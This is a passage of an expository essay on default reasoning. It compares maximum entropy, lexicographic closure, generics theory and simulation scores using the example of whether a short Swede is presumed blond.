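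Suppose that, of ten Swedes, eight are blond, eight are tall, and Jon is one of the two short ones. There are nine choices for the other short Swede and 45 for the pair of dark Swedes, which makes 405 possible populations. Jon is in nine of the 45 possible dark pairs, whoever the other short Swede is, so he is blond in 9 × 36 = 324 of the 405 populations, or exactly 80 per cent. Hair and height are independent here because the two shares fix only how many Swedes are dark and how many are short, and any pair of dark Swedes can go with any pair of short ones.

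The method also covers defaults. Bacchus and colleagues read "Swedes are normally blond" as "almost all Swedes are blond", which makes the degree of belief that Jon is blond 1. They prove a theorem that covers his case. If every class for which we have hair statistics contains either all Swedes or none, and hair comes up nowhere else in the knowledge base, we can use the figure for Swedes and ignore whatever else we know about Jon.

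The principle of maximum entropy gives the same answer by calculus. Entropy, the sum of −p ln p over all the possibilities, measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. When our information fits many distributions, the principle is to adopt the one with the greatest entropy, on the ground that it assumes the least beyond what we know.

For Swedes there are four possibilities. Let b be the share of blonds, t the share of tall people and x the unknown share of people who are both. The share who are blond and short is then b − x, the share who are tall and dark is t − x, and the share who are short and dark is 1 − b − t + x. Entropy is greatest where its derivative with respect to x is zero:

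ln(b − x) + ln(t − x) = ln x + ln(1 − b − t + x)

This means that (b − x)(t − x) = x(1 − b − t + x), which simplifies to x = bt. The share of Swedes who are blond and short is therefore b − bt, or b(1 − t). Since short Swedes make up 1 − t of the population, the share of blonds among them is b. If both majorities are 80 per cent, 64 per cent of Swedes are tall and blond, 16 per cent tall and dark, 16 per cent short and blond, and 4 per cent short and dark.

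The two methods agree because populations with shares near the point of greatest entropy outnumber all others by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of people. Bacchus and colleagues establish this connection for knowledge bases about the properties of individuals, such as hair and height, but it does not extend to relations between people, such as who likes whom.

The result depends on which figures we have. Suppose we know that 80 per cent of Swedes are tall and that 80 per cent of tall Swedes are blond, but not what share of all Swedes are blond. These figures don't limit the share of short Swedes who are blond, so the maximum entropy method gives a short Swede a 50 per cent chance of being blond.

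### Rules of different strength

Goldszmidt, Morris and Pearl had already applied maximum entropy to defaults in 1990, with the same small bound on the exceptions to every rule. Bourne and Parsons (2001), in *Extending the Maximum Entropy Approach to Variable Strength Defaults*, let some rules hold more strongly than others. If ε is a very small number, exceptions to a rule of strength 1 have a probability of about ε, and exceptions to a rule of strength 2 about ε². Each kind of person gets a rank, which is the exponent of ε in their probability. As in c-representations, the rank is the sum of the penalties for the rules the person breaks.

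For the two Swedish rules, the penalties equal the strengths, so we expect Jon to be blond whatever the strengths are. At either height, a dark-haired Swede's rank exceeds a blond one's by the strength of the hair rule. Hair and height are again independent, since multiplying probabilities means adding exponents.

Bourne and Parsons prove, in *Connecting Lexicographic with Maximum Entropy Entailment*, that lexicographic closure gives the same conclusions as maximum entropy for a particular choice of strengths, in which rules about more specific groups tend to be stronger. Suppose we add the rule that short Swedes are normally dark. The hair rule then has strength 1, while the height rule and the new rule both have strength 2. The height rule is stronger than the hair rule because the most normal short Swede is now dark and so breaks both general rules. The strengths rise steeply with more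 levels of specificity. In one of the paper's examples, rules about bears have strength 1, rules about teddy bears have strength 2, and a rule about teddies with loose glass eyes has strength 7.

Bourne and Parsons object that the principles Lehmann used to justify lexicographic closure give no reason why rules about rarer cases should be stronger. They prefer to let people state the strengths themselves. In *Default reasoning using maximum entropy and variable strength defaults*, Bourne (1999) goes further and proposes maximum entropy as a general theory of default reasoning. Bourne argues that familiar patterns, such as inheritance by exceptional subgroups, follow from the meaning of the rules, whereas the designers of other systems built them in. The dispute doesn't affect Jon, because both rules that apply to him are about Swedes in general.

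But redundant rules cause trouble here too. Bourne and Parsons discuss three rules of this form: Swedes are normally tall, Swedes are normally blond, and tall Swedes are normally blond. If we treat the third rule as redundant, we expect Jon to be blond. If we treat the second as redundant, short blond and short dark Swedes have the same rank, and we expect nothing about his hair. Orders of magnitude do not settle which rule is redundant, and Bourne and Parsons leave the choice to the person who wrote the rules.

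### When short people have a figure of their own

The theories disagree more sharply when we also have hair statistics for short people in general. Suppose that 80 per cent of Swedes are blond but only 30 per cent of short people worldwide are. Jon belongs to both classes, and neither contains the other, so Reichenbach's preference for the narrower class does not help. Kyburg's system gives a range from 0 to 1 for the probability that Jon is blond, so we have no expectation about his hair.

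Bacchus and colleagues think it wrong to give up like this. In their example, 15 per cent of people with high cholesterol get heart disease, and we know that Fred has high cholesterol. We then learn that he also smokes heavily, and that 9 per cent of heavy smokers get heart disease. In Kyburg's system, learning this takes us from a belief of 0.15 to no belief at all. Pollock makes a similar complaint. If Bernard tests positive on two unrelated tests for a rare disease, we should think he is more likely to have it than if we had only one of the results.

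The random-worlds method combines the two figures. If the classes barely overlap, the degree of belief is αβ / (αβ + (1 − α)(1 − β)), where α and β are the shares of blond people in the two classes. Jon's case meets this condition if nearly all Swedes are tall and Swedes are a small part of the world's short people. Shares of 0.8 for Swedes and 0.3 for short people give 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63. If short people were also 80 per cent blond, the result would be about 0.94, because the method treats the two classes as separate pieces of evidence for blond hair. Kyburg's system would give 0.8 in that case.

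This formula counts any share below one half as evidence against blond hair, which is strange if blonds are rare overall. If only 20 per cent of all people are blond, compared with 30 per cent of short people, Jon's shortness should count slightly in favour of blond hair.

Pollock argues that we should use this third figure too, and that the three together support a definite estimate. We can calculate one if we assume that being Swedish and being short are independent among blonds and also among non-blonds. The general odds of being blond are 1 to 4. The odds for Swedes, 4 to 1, are 16 times as high, and those for short people, 3 to 7, are about 1.7 times as high. Multiplying the general odds by both factors gives odds of nearly 7 to 1 that Jon is blond, or a probability of 0.87. The table compares the three approaches when 80 per cent of Swedes are blond.

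| Blonds among short people | Kyburg | Random worlds, two figures | Odds calculation, 20 per cent of all people blond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | no expectation | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 30 per cent | no expectation | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 80 per cent | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

In the first row, short people are exactly as likely to be blond as people in general, so shortness is not evidence either way. Only the odds calculation leaves the probability that Jon is blond at 0.8.

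Random worlds gives different results when defaults replace exact figures. If almost all Swedes are blond and 30 per cent of short people are, the degree of belief that Jon, a short Swede, is blond is 1. If almost all Swedes are blond and almost no short people are, the method gives no value, because the answer depends on which rule has fewer exceptions. If we specify that the two rules are equally strong, the value is 0.5.

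The theories also differ in how they treat figures that cover only some short Swedes. Suppose we learn that 20 per cent of short Swedes from Uppsala are blond, but we don't know where Jon comes from. Reichenbach's method doesn't use this figure, because we cannot place Jon in that class. Bacchus and colleagues, adapting an example about moody magpies, take it into account. Jon may be from Uppsala, so the random-worlds method gives a value somewhat below 0.8.

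### Independence out of ignorance

Critics of random worlds and maximum entropy object that both methods turn a lack of information into a substantive claim. Here, we had no idea whether hair color and height are related, yet we concluded that they are not. Whether the objection is fair depends on how we use the result.

Bacchus and colleagues concede that their method is sensitive to the choice of vocabulary. If the only colour word is "white", the degree of belief that an unknown object is white is 1/2. If we divide "not white" into red and blue, it drops to 1/3. The basic result about Jon does not have this weakness. If we divide dark hair into brown and black, each population with 200 dark-haired Swedes becomes 2^200 populations, regardless of which Swedes are short, so Jon is still blond in 80 per cent of the populations.

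The value of 0.63 does change with the vocabulary. It assumes that half of the people who are neither Swedish nor short are blond. With separate words for brown and black, that default share becomes one third, and the same two figures give Jon a probability of about 0.77 of being blond. Joseph Halpern and Daphne Koller, two of Bacchus's co-authors, have shown that essentially any interesting method that goes beyond deduction depends on vocabulary in some such way. It is still awkward that a new word for hair colour changes our expectation about Jon.

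The random-worlds method has a worse problem with learning from samples. Suppose we examine 100 of the 200 short Swedes, not including Jon, and find that only 50 are blond. Most people would then be less confident that Jon is blond, but the method raises his probability of being blond from 0.80 to 0.83. Since 800 of the 1,000 Swedes are blond and 50 of those are in the sample, 750 of the other 900 are blond. The method treats each of those 900 as equally likely to be blond, whether tall or short.

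Bacchus and colleagues describe this failure themselves, in an example about birds. Their method treats a sample and everything outside it as two unrelated populations. They mention that this is apparently why Rudolf Carnap, who had developed an early version of the method, lost enthusiasm for it. They also tried a variant, called random propensities, in which every trait has an unknown tendency to occur. This variant does learn from samples, but too readily. Given that all giraffes are tall, it implies that almost everything is tall.

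The survey example shows the problem with treating all populations as equally likely. This assumes in advance that the hair color of some short Swedes is no evidence about the hair color of others. Someone who really did not know whether height and hair color are related would let the survey change their mind.

Defenders of the independence assumption have several replies. Bacchus and colleagues assume that the knowledge base contains everything the reasoner knows, so anyone who suspects a connection between height and hair color should add it. Bourne and Parsons argue that any distribution other than the one with maximum entropy makes additional assumptions, which would also need justification. Pollock replies that without assuming independence we could not calculate most of the probabilities we need. These are good reasons to start from independence, but they do not justify keeping it when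 evidence about short Swedes comes in.

We can arrive at 0.8 without assuming that height and hair colour are independent. Suppose we sort the 1,000 Swedes by height into five bands of 200, with the short Swedes in the lowest. The shares of blonds in the bands may differ greatly, but they average 80 per cent. If we have no idea which bands are blonder, we should expect 80 per cent in each, including Jon's. It is still quite possible that the true share among short Swedes is 60 or 95 per cent, and a survey of short Swedes would then move our expectation toward the true share.

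This argument assumes that nothing we know sets the lowest height band apart. Retzius and Fürst would have rejected that assumption for the Swedish conscripts because they suspected that some of the short men came from foreign groups. Someone who thinks unusual height is itself a sign of unusual hair would also reject it.

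## What the rule says and whether height bears on hair colour

A third answer is that we cannot yet say whether to presume that Jon is blond. The methods described so far start from the premises that most Swedes are blond and most are tall, and disagree about what follows for a short Swede. On this third view, we first have to settle what someone asserts by calling Swedes blond and tall, and whether height bears on hair colour among Swedes.

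### One rule or two

The 1992 wording, "most Swedes are blond and tall", can be written as one rule or two. Lehmann called his two-rule version formally equivalent to that wording. The one-rule and two-rule versions are equivalent in System P but not under lexicographic closure, where only the two-rule version leads us to presume that Jon is blond.

Suppose Eva accepts only the combined rule, that Swedes are normally both blond and tall, and so has no expectation about Jon's hair. Someone then asks her whether Swedes are normally blond. She says yes, since this follows from her rule, and adds it as a second rule. A short dark Swede now breaks both rules and a short blond one breaks only the combined rule, so Eva expects Jon to be blond, though she has learned nothing new about Swedes. Lehmann uses an example of this form to show that adding a rule that already follows from existing ones can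 lead to new conclusions.

Maximum entropy is just as sensitive. From two separate shares of 80 per cent, it gave a short Swede an 80 per cent chance of being blond. Suppose instead we know only that 70 per cent of Swedes are both blond and tall. The method then divides the other 30 per cent equally among the three remaining combinations, 10 per cent each. Blonds and tall people each still make up 80 per cent of Swedes, but only half of short Swedes are blond, so Jon's chance of being blond is 50 per cent.

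The difference arises because the separate shares of blond and tall Swedes do not determine the share who are both. If 80 per cent are blond, 80 per cent are tall and a share x are both, the share of blonds among short Swedes is (0.8 − x)/0.2. This is 100 per cent if x is 60 per cent, 80 per cent if x is 64 per cent, 50 per cent if x is 70 per cent, and zero if x is 80 per cent. So with the separate shares fixed, the more Swedes are both tall and blond, the less likely a short one is to be blond.

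Ordinary language does not settle which reading is right. The linguist Ariel Cohen notes in *Default Reasoning and Generics* (1997) that "Peacocks have a magnificent blue tail and lay whitish eggs" is acceptable only as two statements, because no peacock does both. Cohen thinks hearers strongly prefer the two-statement reading. "Peacocks are blue-tailed egg-layers" hardly allows that reading and is false. By this test, "Swedes are blond and tall" is more naturally two rules, although the 1992 wording uses "most" and is literally one statement.

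Stress can produce another rule. Cohen holds that we judge such a sentence against a set of alternatives determined by the stressed word. "Piranhas live in freshwater tanks" is true with the stress on "freshwater", because most piranhas in tanks live in fresh water, but false with the stress on "tanks", because most piranhas in fresh water live in rivers. By the same reasoning, "Swedes are tall blonds", with the stress on "blonds", compares tall Swedes of different hair colours. It is true if most tall Swedes are blond, and it does not cover short Swedes.

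| What we have accepted about Swedes | Lexicographic closure on Jon's hair | Chance that Jon is blond under maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent are blond; 80 per cent are tall | blond | 80 per cent |
| 70 per cent are both blond and tall | no expectation | 50 per cent |
| 80 per cent are tall; 80 per cent of the tall are blond | no expectation | 50 per cent |

(For lexicographic closure, read each figure as "normally".)

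Delgrande thinks the wording should matter. A default is both an assertion about the world and a tool for drawing conclusions about an individual. As assertions, "birds fly" and "birds build nests" are together true in exactly the same circumstances as "birds fly and build nests". But if we know that a bird does not fly, only the two separate defaults let us conclude that it builds nests.

This is a fair description of how people use rules, but it leaves open when we may split a combined rule in two. Suppose the morning train normally leaves on time and normally arrives on time, and we learn that today it left late. If we write these as two separate rules, lexicographic closure still has us expect it to arrive on time. Nobody would expect that, because we know that a late departure tends to cause a late arrival. We can fix this by adding a rule about late departures or by keeping the two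 traits in one rule, but both fixes use knowledge of the connection that the two original rules leave out. In Jon's case we don't know whether the traits are connected, and writing two rules in effect assumes that they aren't.

### Most Swedes and Swedes in general

"Swedes are blond" is a generic, a sentence that generalises without a word such as "all" or "most". A generic does not simply mean that most members of a group have a trait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* notes that people reject "humans are right-handed", although over 90 per cent of humans are, and accept "ticks carry Lyme disease", although only about 1 per cent of ticks do.

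Some generics are true even though most members of the group lack the trait, and these give us no reason to expect the trait in an individual. Cohen's example is "Bulgarians are good weightlifters", which can be true although very few Bulgarians are. He explains such sentences as comparing the group with other groups, and adds that they give us no reason to think that Boris, a Bulgarian, lifts weights well. "Swedes are blond" may sometimes be a sentence of this kind. For example, most of the conscripts of the 1890s were not blond in the narrow sense of yellow-haired, but Swedes might still have been yellow-haired more often than people of other nations. If the sentence is meant this way, we should not presume even a Swede of unknown height to be blond. Stegenga (2024) defends probabilistic accounts in *The Natural Probability Theory of Stereotypes*, arguing that sentences such as "Canadians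 are nice" can take several forms, each involving a different kind of conditional probability.

Delgrande reads "birds fly" as "birds normally fly" and argues that this is not a claim about numbers either, since it would still be true if someone held down every existing bird. Similarly, if every Swede dyed their hair black tomorrow, "Swedes are normally blond" might still be true in Delgrande's sense, but we should not expect Jon to be blond. To infer what to expect from what is normal, we also have to assume that the world is running normally. Cohen, in *Generics, Frequency Adverbs, and Probability*, objects that we could not tell which generics are true, because we can never observe a perfectly normal world. Cohen instead ties generics to the frequencies we would find if the regularities we observe now continued.

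### Cohen's test for a true generic

Cohen requires more than a majority for generics that do support expectations. Most people in the world have black hair, but "People have black hair" sounds wrong. According to Cohen, this is because we readily divide people by region or ethnic group, and in some of these groups, such as Scandinavians, many people do not have black hair. "People usually have black hair" is fine, because "usually" requires only that the pattern be stable over time.

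Cohen (2004), in *Generics and Mental Representations*, states the requirement precisely. A division of a group is salient if it reflects how people mentally represent the group. A generic presupposes that, for every salient division, the trait's probability is either high in every part or low in every part. If this presupposition fails, the sentence is odd rather than false. This matters for default reasoning because we use generics as rules. We conclude from "ravens are black" that a particular raven is black only if we may assume that we are not in an exceptional place, such as a sanctuary for albino ravens.

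Suppose height is a salient way of dividing Swedes. Then anyone who properly asserts "Swedes are blond" is committed to most short Swedes being blond, so accepting the rule answers the question about Jon. But the same division makes "Swedes are tall" unacceptable, because no short Swedes are tall. Cohen rejects "Buildings are less than 1000 feet tall" for this reason, although nearly all buildings are. So where height is salient, we cannot accept the rule that made Jon exceptional. If the hair rule is the only one, even rational closure leads us to expect a short Swede to be blond.

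If height is not salient, both generics can be acceptable, but the one about hair then need not hold among short Swedes. So on Cohen's account, the usual puzzle about Jon arises only when the hair rule does not settle whether short Swedes are generally blond.

Cohen's evidence about nations suggests that this is the usual situation. In experiments from the early 1970s, people grouped nations by Cold War alignment, economic development, geography and culture. Height was not one of these dimensions. Cohen uses the result to explain why "Americans own homes" sounds wrong although two thirds do. Likewise, "Swedes are blond" would require a blond majority in every part of the country but not at every height.

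Context can make people notice other ways of dividing a group. When people were asked to compare professions from a tax auditor's point of view, likelihood of tax fraud became one of the dimensions they used. Hearing that Jon is short may similarly lead us to divide Swedes by height. But that happens after we have accepted the rule, and it cannot extend what the speaker vouched for.

People also differ in what they are willing to assert. In an informal study, Cohen found that almost everyone agreed that birds usually fly, but many were unsure about "Birds fly" and brought up the penguin. Two people can therefore write the same default in a knowledge base after checking different things. If someone means only "Swedes are usually blond", nothing follows about short Swedes beyond the limits derived from the two majorities.

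### Relevance

We must also settle whether Jon's shortness matters to his hair colour. Delgrande argues that default conclusions about individuals should rest on relevance, not on how normal those individuals are. Besides the drowning problem, Delgrande points out that presumably every person is exceptional in some way, so a theory that applied defaults only to normal individuals could support few conclusions about anybody.

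Delgrande compares defaults to statements in a naive scientific theory, such as "copper conducts electricity". We would still expect a copper wire to conduct if we knew that it had bends in it or came from a place called Copper Mountain, but not if we knew that it contained significant impurities or was under water. The bends and the water both distinguish the wire from other wires, but only the water matters to conduction.

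On this view, relevance relates two traits and a class. A broken wing is relevant to whether a bird flies, and the question about Jon is whether shortness is relevant to whether a Swede is blond. Shortness could be relevant to hair colour among people in general but not among Swedes, or the other way round. An explanation of why Swedes are blond would help answer this, just as understanding copper explains why water matters. If Swedes are mostly blond because of their ancestry, shortness matters if it is a sign of different ancestry. Shortness due to a childhood illness would not be such a sign.

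Delgrande also sketches a procedure under which we may apply a default that follows from our rules if, roughly, every contrary rule that fits the individual concerns a more general group. "Swedes are normally blond" fits Jon, and no contrary rule about short Swedes follows from the two majorities, so the procedure leads us to expect him to be blond.

But the sketch also allows the opposite conclusion. Since Swedes are normally tall, they are normally tall or dark. This default follows from our rules too, and no contrary default follows for short Swedes. The procedure therefore lets us conclude that Jon is tall or dark, and since he is short, he must be dark.

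The obvious repair is to disregard "tall or dark", because its only support was the rule about height, which Jon breaks. That requires tracking which rule each conclusion depends on, so the way we write the rules matters again. If someone accepted "Swedes are tall or dark" as a separate rule, we would no longer have that reason to disregard it. Delgrande only outlines the procedure and calls for a proper theory of relevance. The example shows that such a theory must do more than check for a contrary rule.

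Cohen's 1997 account of default reasoning requires us to use all the information we have, so for Jon we need a rule about short Swedes. If there is none, we draw no conclusion, as with the man who is both a Quaker and a Republican. Cohen makes an exception for irrelevant information, such as the fact that a mammal has a cold when the question is how it bears its young. Here "irrelevant" means conditionally independent. Shortness is irrelevant to hair colour among Swedes if the share who are both short and blond equals the share who are short times the share who are blond.

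Jon's case does not need height and hair colour to be exactly independent. For Cohen, a rule is adequate if it holds more than half the time. If 80 per cent of Swedes are blond and 80 per cent are tall, "short Swedes are blond" is adequate as long as fewer than 70 per cent of Swedes are both blond and tall. If the two traits were independent, that share would be 64 per cent, well below the limit.

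### A country with two regions

An invented population shows how shortness can be relevant to hair colour without affecting it. Region one has 80 per cent of the people, of whom 85 per cent are tall and 80 per cent are blond. Region two has the other 20 per cent, of whom 40 per cent are tall and 10 per cent are blond. Within each region, hair colour and height are unrelated. For 1,000 people, the numbers are as follows.

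| | Tall and blond | Tall and dark | Short and blond | Short and dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region one | 544 | 136 | 96 | 24 |
| Region two | 8 | 72 | 12 | 108 |
| Whole country | 552 | 208 | 108 | 132 |

In the whole country, 76 per cent of people are tall and 66 per cent are blond, so both are majority traits. But only 108 of the 240 short people (45 per cent) are blond, so someone who expects a short inhabitant to be blond will be wrong more often than right.

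In this example, shortness is evidence of where a person lives, since region two has a fifth of the population but half of the short people. It does not itself make anyone's hair darker. Shortness is therefore relevant to hair colour only if we do not already know the region. A short person from region one is blond with a probability of 80 per cent, the same as a tall person from there.

The example is a counterexample to reasoning from "most", but not to reasoning from a generic in Cohen's sense. Only 10 per cent of people in region two are blond, so a speaker who thinks of the country by region could not properly call its people blond. Cohen's condition also gives some protection against such cases when the speaker does not divide people by height. If height is unrelated to hair colour within each region, the share of blonds among short people is an average of the regional shares, weighted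 by where short people live. So if every region has a large blond majority, short people must have one too.

### A policy for someone who does not know

A natural objection to the third answer is that it does not help someone who is about to meet Jon and cannot find out whether height bears on hair colour. That person will either expect him to be blond or not, and having no expectation is also a policy. Lehmann and Magidor asked about someone in this position.

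In Delgrande's example, we expect a copper wire to conduct if nothing we know is relevant to its not conducting, so we treat information of unknown relevance as irrelevant. Lehmann's presumption of independence has the same effect. By contrast, if we have no rule about short Swedes, Cohen's rule allows a conclusion only if we are prepared to assume independence. So even people who agree that the answer depends on relevance can disagree about what to do when they don't know whether something is relevant.

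One way to compare the policies is to change the example without changing what the reasoner knows. In each row of the next table, the regions keep their sizes and their shares of blonds. Only their shares of tall people change, and 76 per cent of the whole country is still tall and 66 per cent blond.

| Tall in region one | Tall in region two | Short people who live in region two | Blonds among short people |
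|---|---|---|---|
| 85 per cent | 40 per cent | 50 per cent | 45 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 60 per cent | 33 per cent | 57 per cent |
| 76 per cent | 76 per cent | 20 per cent | 66 per cent |
| 72.5 per cent | 90 per cent | 8 per cent | 74 per cent |

A reasoner who knows only the two majorities cannot tell these countries apart. A hidden connection between height and hair colour could equally make short people blond more often or less often than others, so its mere possibility is no reason to expect short Swedes to be blond less often. The connection would also have to be strong to remove the blond majority. With these hair colours, more than three in seven short people would have to live in region two, over twice its share of the population. Both points favour presuming that Jon is blond.

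The two directions may not be equally likely, however. People often describe a nation by the traits of its largest group. If a smaller group has a different origin, its members may well lack several of these traits at once, and then lacking one is a sign of lacking the others. Retzius and Fürst suspected something of this kind about the short conscripts. Their survey did not confirm it for hair colour, but it was a reasonable kind of suspicion, and someone who held it before seeing the figures had a reason to be less confident that a short Swede was blond.

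The reply succeeds in part. We can still expect Jon to be blond when we don't know whether his height is relevant, and if we have no idea how height and hair colour might be connected, it is better to presume that they aren't than to treat every possible connection as an actual one. But this presumption weakens as we learn things that count against the default conclusion. If we know that the train left late, or that short people come mostly from a dark-haired region, we have a reason to doubt that conclusion even if nobody has written the reason down as a rule, and formal methods that consider only the written rules will miss it.

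## How often inheritance succeeds in simulated populations

The presumption that height and hair colour are unconnected will be right about some populations and wrong about others. To find out how often, researchers can simulate populations, give different reasoning systems a few true rules about each, and compare the systems' conclusions with the actual proportions. *Reward versus risk in uncertain inference* (Schurz and Thorn, 2012) compared four systems in this way and found that System Z best balanced drawing informative conclusions with avoiding false ones. None of the four was a moderate system that lets exceptional subgroups inherit majority traits, but Thorn and colleagues added one in 2015.

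### The experiment

Each population has four yes-or-no traits, which makes 16 kinds of individual. The program draws 15 random numbers between 0 and 1. These set the share of individuals with the first trait, then the share with the second trait among those who have the first and among those who lack it, and so on. The program then picks four rules at random from those that hold for a minimum share of their group, called the threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, two of the four rules might be that Swedes are blond and that Swedes are tall. Thorn and colleagues ran 5,000 populations at each of six thresholds.

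System P and System Z work as described earlier. MinC uses a single c-representation, the one with the lowest ranks overall, so under it we expect Jon to be blond. The boldest system, QC (for "quasi-classical"), treats every rule as strict. If all Swedes are tall, there can be no short ones, so any conclusion about short Swedes follows, including both that they are blond and that they are dark.

Each conclusion comes with a lower bound that the true share should at least reach. The bound is 1 minus the sum of the shares of exceptions to the rules used to reach the conclusion. If 80 per cent of Swedes are blond and 80 per cent are tall, System P uses both rules to conclude that tall Swedes are blond, so its bound is 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6. That is safe, since the true minimum is 0.75. MinC uses only the hair rule to conclude that short Swedes are blond, so its bound is 0.8, which is unsafe because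 the true share could be zero. Thorn and colleagues count an overestimate when the bound is higher than the true share.

Each conclusion's score is 1/3 minus the distance between its bound and the true share. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by 1/3 on average, so random guessing scores 0. The bound of 0.8 for short Swedes would score 0.33 if exactly 80 per cent of them were blond, 0.03 if half were, and −0.47 if none were.

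### The scores

The table shows the average score per conclusion. For each system after P, it covers only the conclusions that the system adds to those of the one before it. The last column, calculated from the totals that Thorn and colleagues report, gives the number of additional overestimates per 100 additional conclusions when moving from Z to MinC.

| Threshold | P | Z beyond P | MinC beyond Z | QC beyond MinC | Extra overestimates per 100 extra conclusions, MinC over Z |
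|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.143 | 0.114 | 0.082 | 0.003 | 61 |
| 0.6 | 0.206 | 0.121 | 0.077 | −0.035 | 69 |
| 0.7 | 0.256 | 0.125 | 0.066 | −0.079 | 75 |
| 0.8 | 0.300 | 0.129 | 0.046 | −0.134 | 85 |
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.136 | 0.003 | −0.175 | 97 |
| 0.99 | 0.333 | 0.227 | 0.152 | −0.196 | 100 |

Conclusions like the one about Jon are in the fourth column. At a threshold of 0.8, MinC drew 184,751 conclusions and Z drew 175,412, a difference of 9,339. Of these, 8,478 were cases of inheritance, mostly by exceptional subgroups, since Z already covers ordinary ones. MinC also made 7,947 more overestimates than Z. Z drew only 211 conclusions that MinC did not.

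The additional conclusions score only slightly above 0 at every threshold, and at 0.9 they are hardly better than random guesses. Thorn and colleagues consider MinC "a promising option", reasoning that Z is also riskier than P and that its risks are generally worth taking.

A score of 0 is easy to beat, though. If the true shares were spread evenly between 0 and 1, someone who always answered "one half" would miss by 0.25 on average and score 0.083. This benchmark is rough because the true shares are not spread quite evenly. The inferences Z adds to P score above it at every threshold. Those MinC adds to Z score just below it at 0.5, well below it from 0.7 to 0.9, and above it only at 0.99.

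QC's additions do worse than random guessing at every threshold above 0.5. This is strong evidence against ignoring exceptions altogether, but it has little bearing on Jon's case. QC applies the hair rule to short Swedes even if we have accepted that they are normally dark, and it concludes that they are both blond and dark. No one who expects Jon to be blond defends that.

### Why exceptional subgroups do worse

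Nothing in the simulation makes short Swedes resemble tall ones. If the program sets height before hair colour, the shares of blonds among short and tall Swedes are separate random numbers. A rule about all Swedes may still tell us something about the short ones.

The rule is evidence about short Swedes, because the reasoner receives it only if it is true. Suppose exactly 80 per cent of Swedes are tall, and we keep only the populations in which at least 80 per cent of all Swedes are blond. If few short Swedes are blond, nearly all tall ones must be, which seldom happens by chance. A calculation shows that most short Swedes are blond in three quarters of the remaining populations, and that the average share of short Swedes who are blond is two thirds.

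How often inheritance succeeds depends on the size of the subgroup. If short Swedes make up half the population, they must have a blond majority. If they make up only 5 per cent, their hair hardly affects the total, and they have a blond majority in 54 per cent of the populations.

This probably accounts for most of the gap between Z and MinC, because the exceptional subgroups to which only MinC extends traits tend to be smaller. The simulations therefore support the defenders of rational closure in holding that inheritance is riskier for exceptional subgroups. The trait still carries over more often than not, however, so the simulations do not support the stronger policy of expecting nothing.

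Real Swedes differ from these random populations in two ways that have opposite effects on inheritance. People in one country share ancestry and surroundings, so a trait that is common among them is likely to be common in most subgroups too. The simulation leaves out this resemblance, so inheritance succeeds less often than it would among people who are alike. But real traits also cluster, as in the invented country with two regions. Such countries may arise more often in reality than in the simulation, which produces them only by chance.

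### What counts as an overestimate

The bounds are a weak point of the scoring because the rule that produces them is guaranteed to be valid only for System P. Thorn and Schurz (2013), in *A Utility Based Evaluation of Logico-Probabilistic Systems*, state a condition under which it also holds for System Z. For the conclusion that Swedish cyclists are blond, the condition is that cyclists are blond at least as often as Swedes in general, which is what we want to find out.

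Thorn and colleagues defend the rule as a reasonable extension, since Z and MinC are strengthenings of P, but they grant that the bounds could be set in other ways. The choice of bounds most affects the count of overestimates. If height and hair colour were unconnected, the share of blonds among short Swedes would vary a little around 80 per cent, and a bound of 0.8 would be too high about half the time, however good the inference was. Thorn and Schurz (2016), in *Qualitative probabilistic inference under varied entropy levels*, make the same point with the example of an oracle that always overestimates by 0.0001, and so is always in error despite being very accurate.

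At a threshold of 0.99, for example, MinC drew 1,632 more conclusions than Z and made 1,632 more overestimates, so apparently every additional bound was too high. Yet the average score of 0.152 means that the bounds missed the true shares by only about 0.18. With four rules that each hold for at least 99 per cent of their group, no bound can be below 0.96, so the true shares must have averaged about 80 per cent. A reasoner would usually have been right to expect the trait in a given member of these subgroups, but wrong to claim that it was nearly universal.

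Someone about to meet Jon only needs to know whether he is more likely to be blond than not, but Thorn and colleagues score the accuracy of the bound and do not count how often the inherited trait was a majority trait. Thorn and Schurz conjecture that lowering the bounds for Z's additions would improve their scores. This would presumably also help MinC's additions, whose bounds were too high even more often.

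### Scoring by bets

In their 2013 study, Thorn and Schurz suspected that their earlier scores penalised bold systems too heavily. Under the distance score, a system can lose points even for a true conclusion. If it concludes that at least 60 per cent of short Swedes are blond when 95 per cent are, it loses 0.02 points, but it loses none if it draws no conclusion.

They therefore added a score based on betting. Imagine a ticket that pays 1 if a short Swede is blond, with the money back if the Swede turns out to be tall. A reasoner with the bound r buys the ticket at any price below r, and the price is a random number between 0 and 1. If p is the true share of blonds among short Swedes and c is the share of the population who are short Swedes, the expected profit is

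c × (p² − (p − r)²) / 2

In a population where 20 per cent of Swedes are short and the bound is 0.8, the expected profit is 0.064 if 80 per cent of short Swedes are blond, 0.016 if half are, and −0.064 if none are. The policy of expecting blond hair is profitable whenever the proportion of short Swedes who are blond is more than half the bound, which here means more than 40 per cent. This is a lenient test, because the reasoner profits from cheap tickets even when the bound is much too high.

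Thorn and Schurz ran 1,000 populations for each combination of one to four rules and six thresholds. Their results for the older scores were very similar to those of 2012. Under the betting score, QC did better than before, and at low thresholds its total sometimes beat Z's. But the conclusions QC added to Z earned less on average than fixed bounds chosen without looking at any rules, such as one half for everything, while those Z added to P earned more than such bounds. Thorn and Schurz concluded that any system better than Z probably lies between Z and QC and is much closer in strength to Z. MinC fits that description, but the 2015 experiment scored it only by distance, so we do not know what its additional conclusions would earn in bets.

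### Orderly and disorderly populations

Randomly generated populations tend to be moderately orderly. To test whether this had favoured Z, Thorn and Schurz varied the entropy of the populations in their 2016 study. With 16 kinds of individual, entropy ranges from 0, when everyone is of the same kind, to 4, when all kinds are equally common. It is at most 2 if the four traits form two pairs and the traits in each pair occur only together. Thorn and Schurz regard populations with entropy below 2 as unrealistically orderly. The populations in the 2012 study had an average entropy of about 2.9.

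The simulations generated 1,000 populations for each of seven levels and used three rules that each held for at least 90 per cent of its group. The table gives the average score per conclusion for five of the levels.

| Entropy | Z beyond P, distance score | Z beyond P, betting score | QC beyond Z, distance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.236 | 0.038 | −0.130 |
| 3 | 0.191 | 0.056 | −0.173 |
| 2 | 0.074 | 0.068 | −0.197 |
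| 1 | −0.018 | 0.080 | −0.209 |
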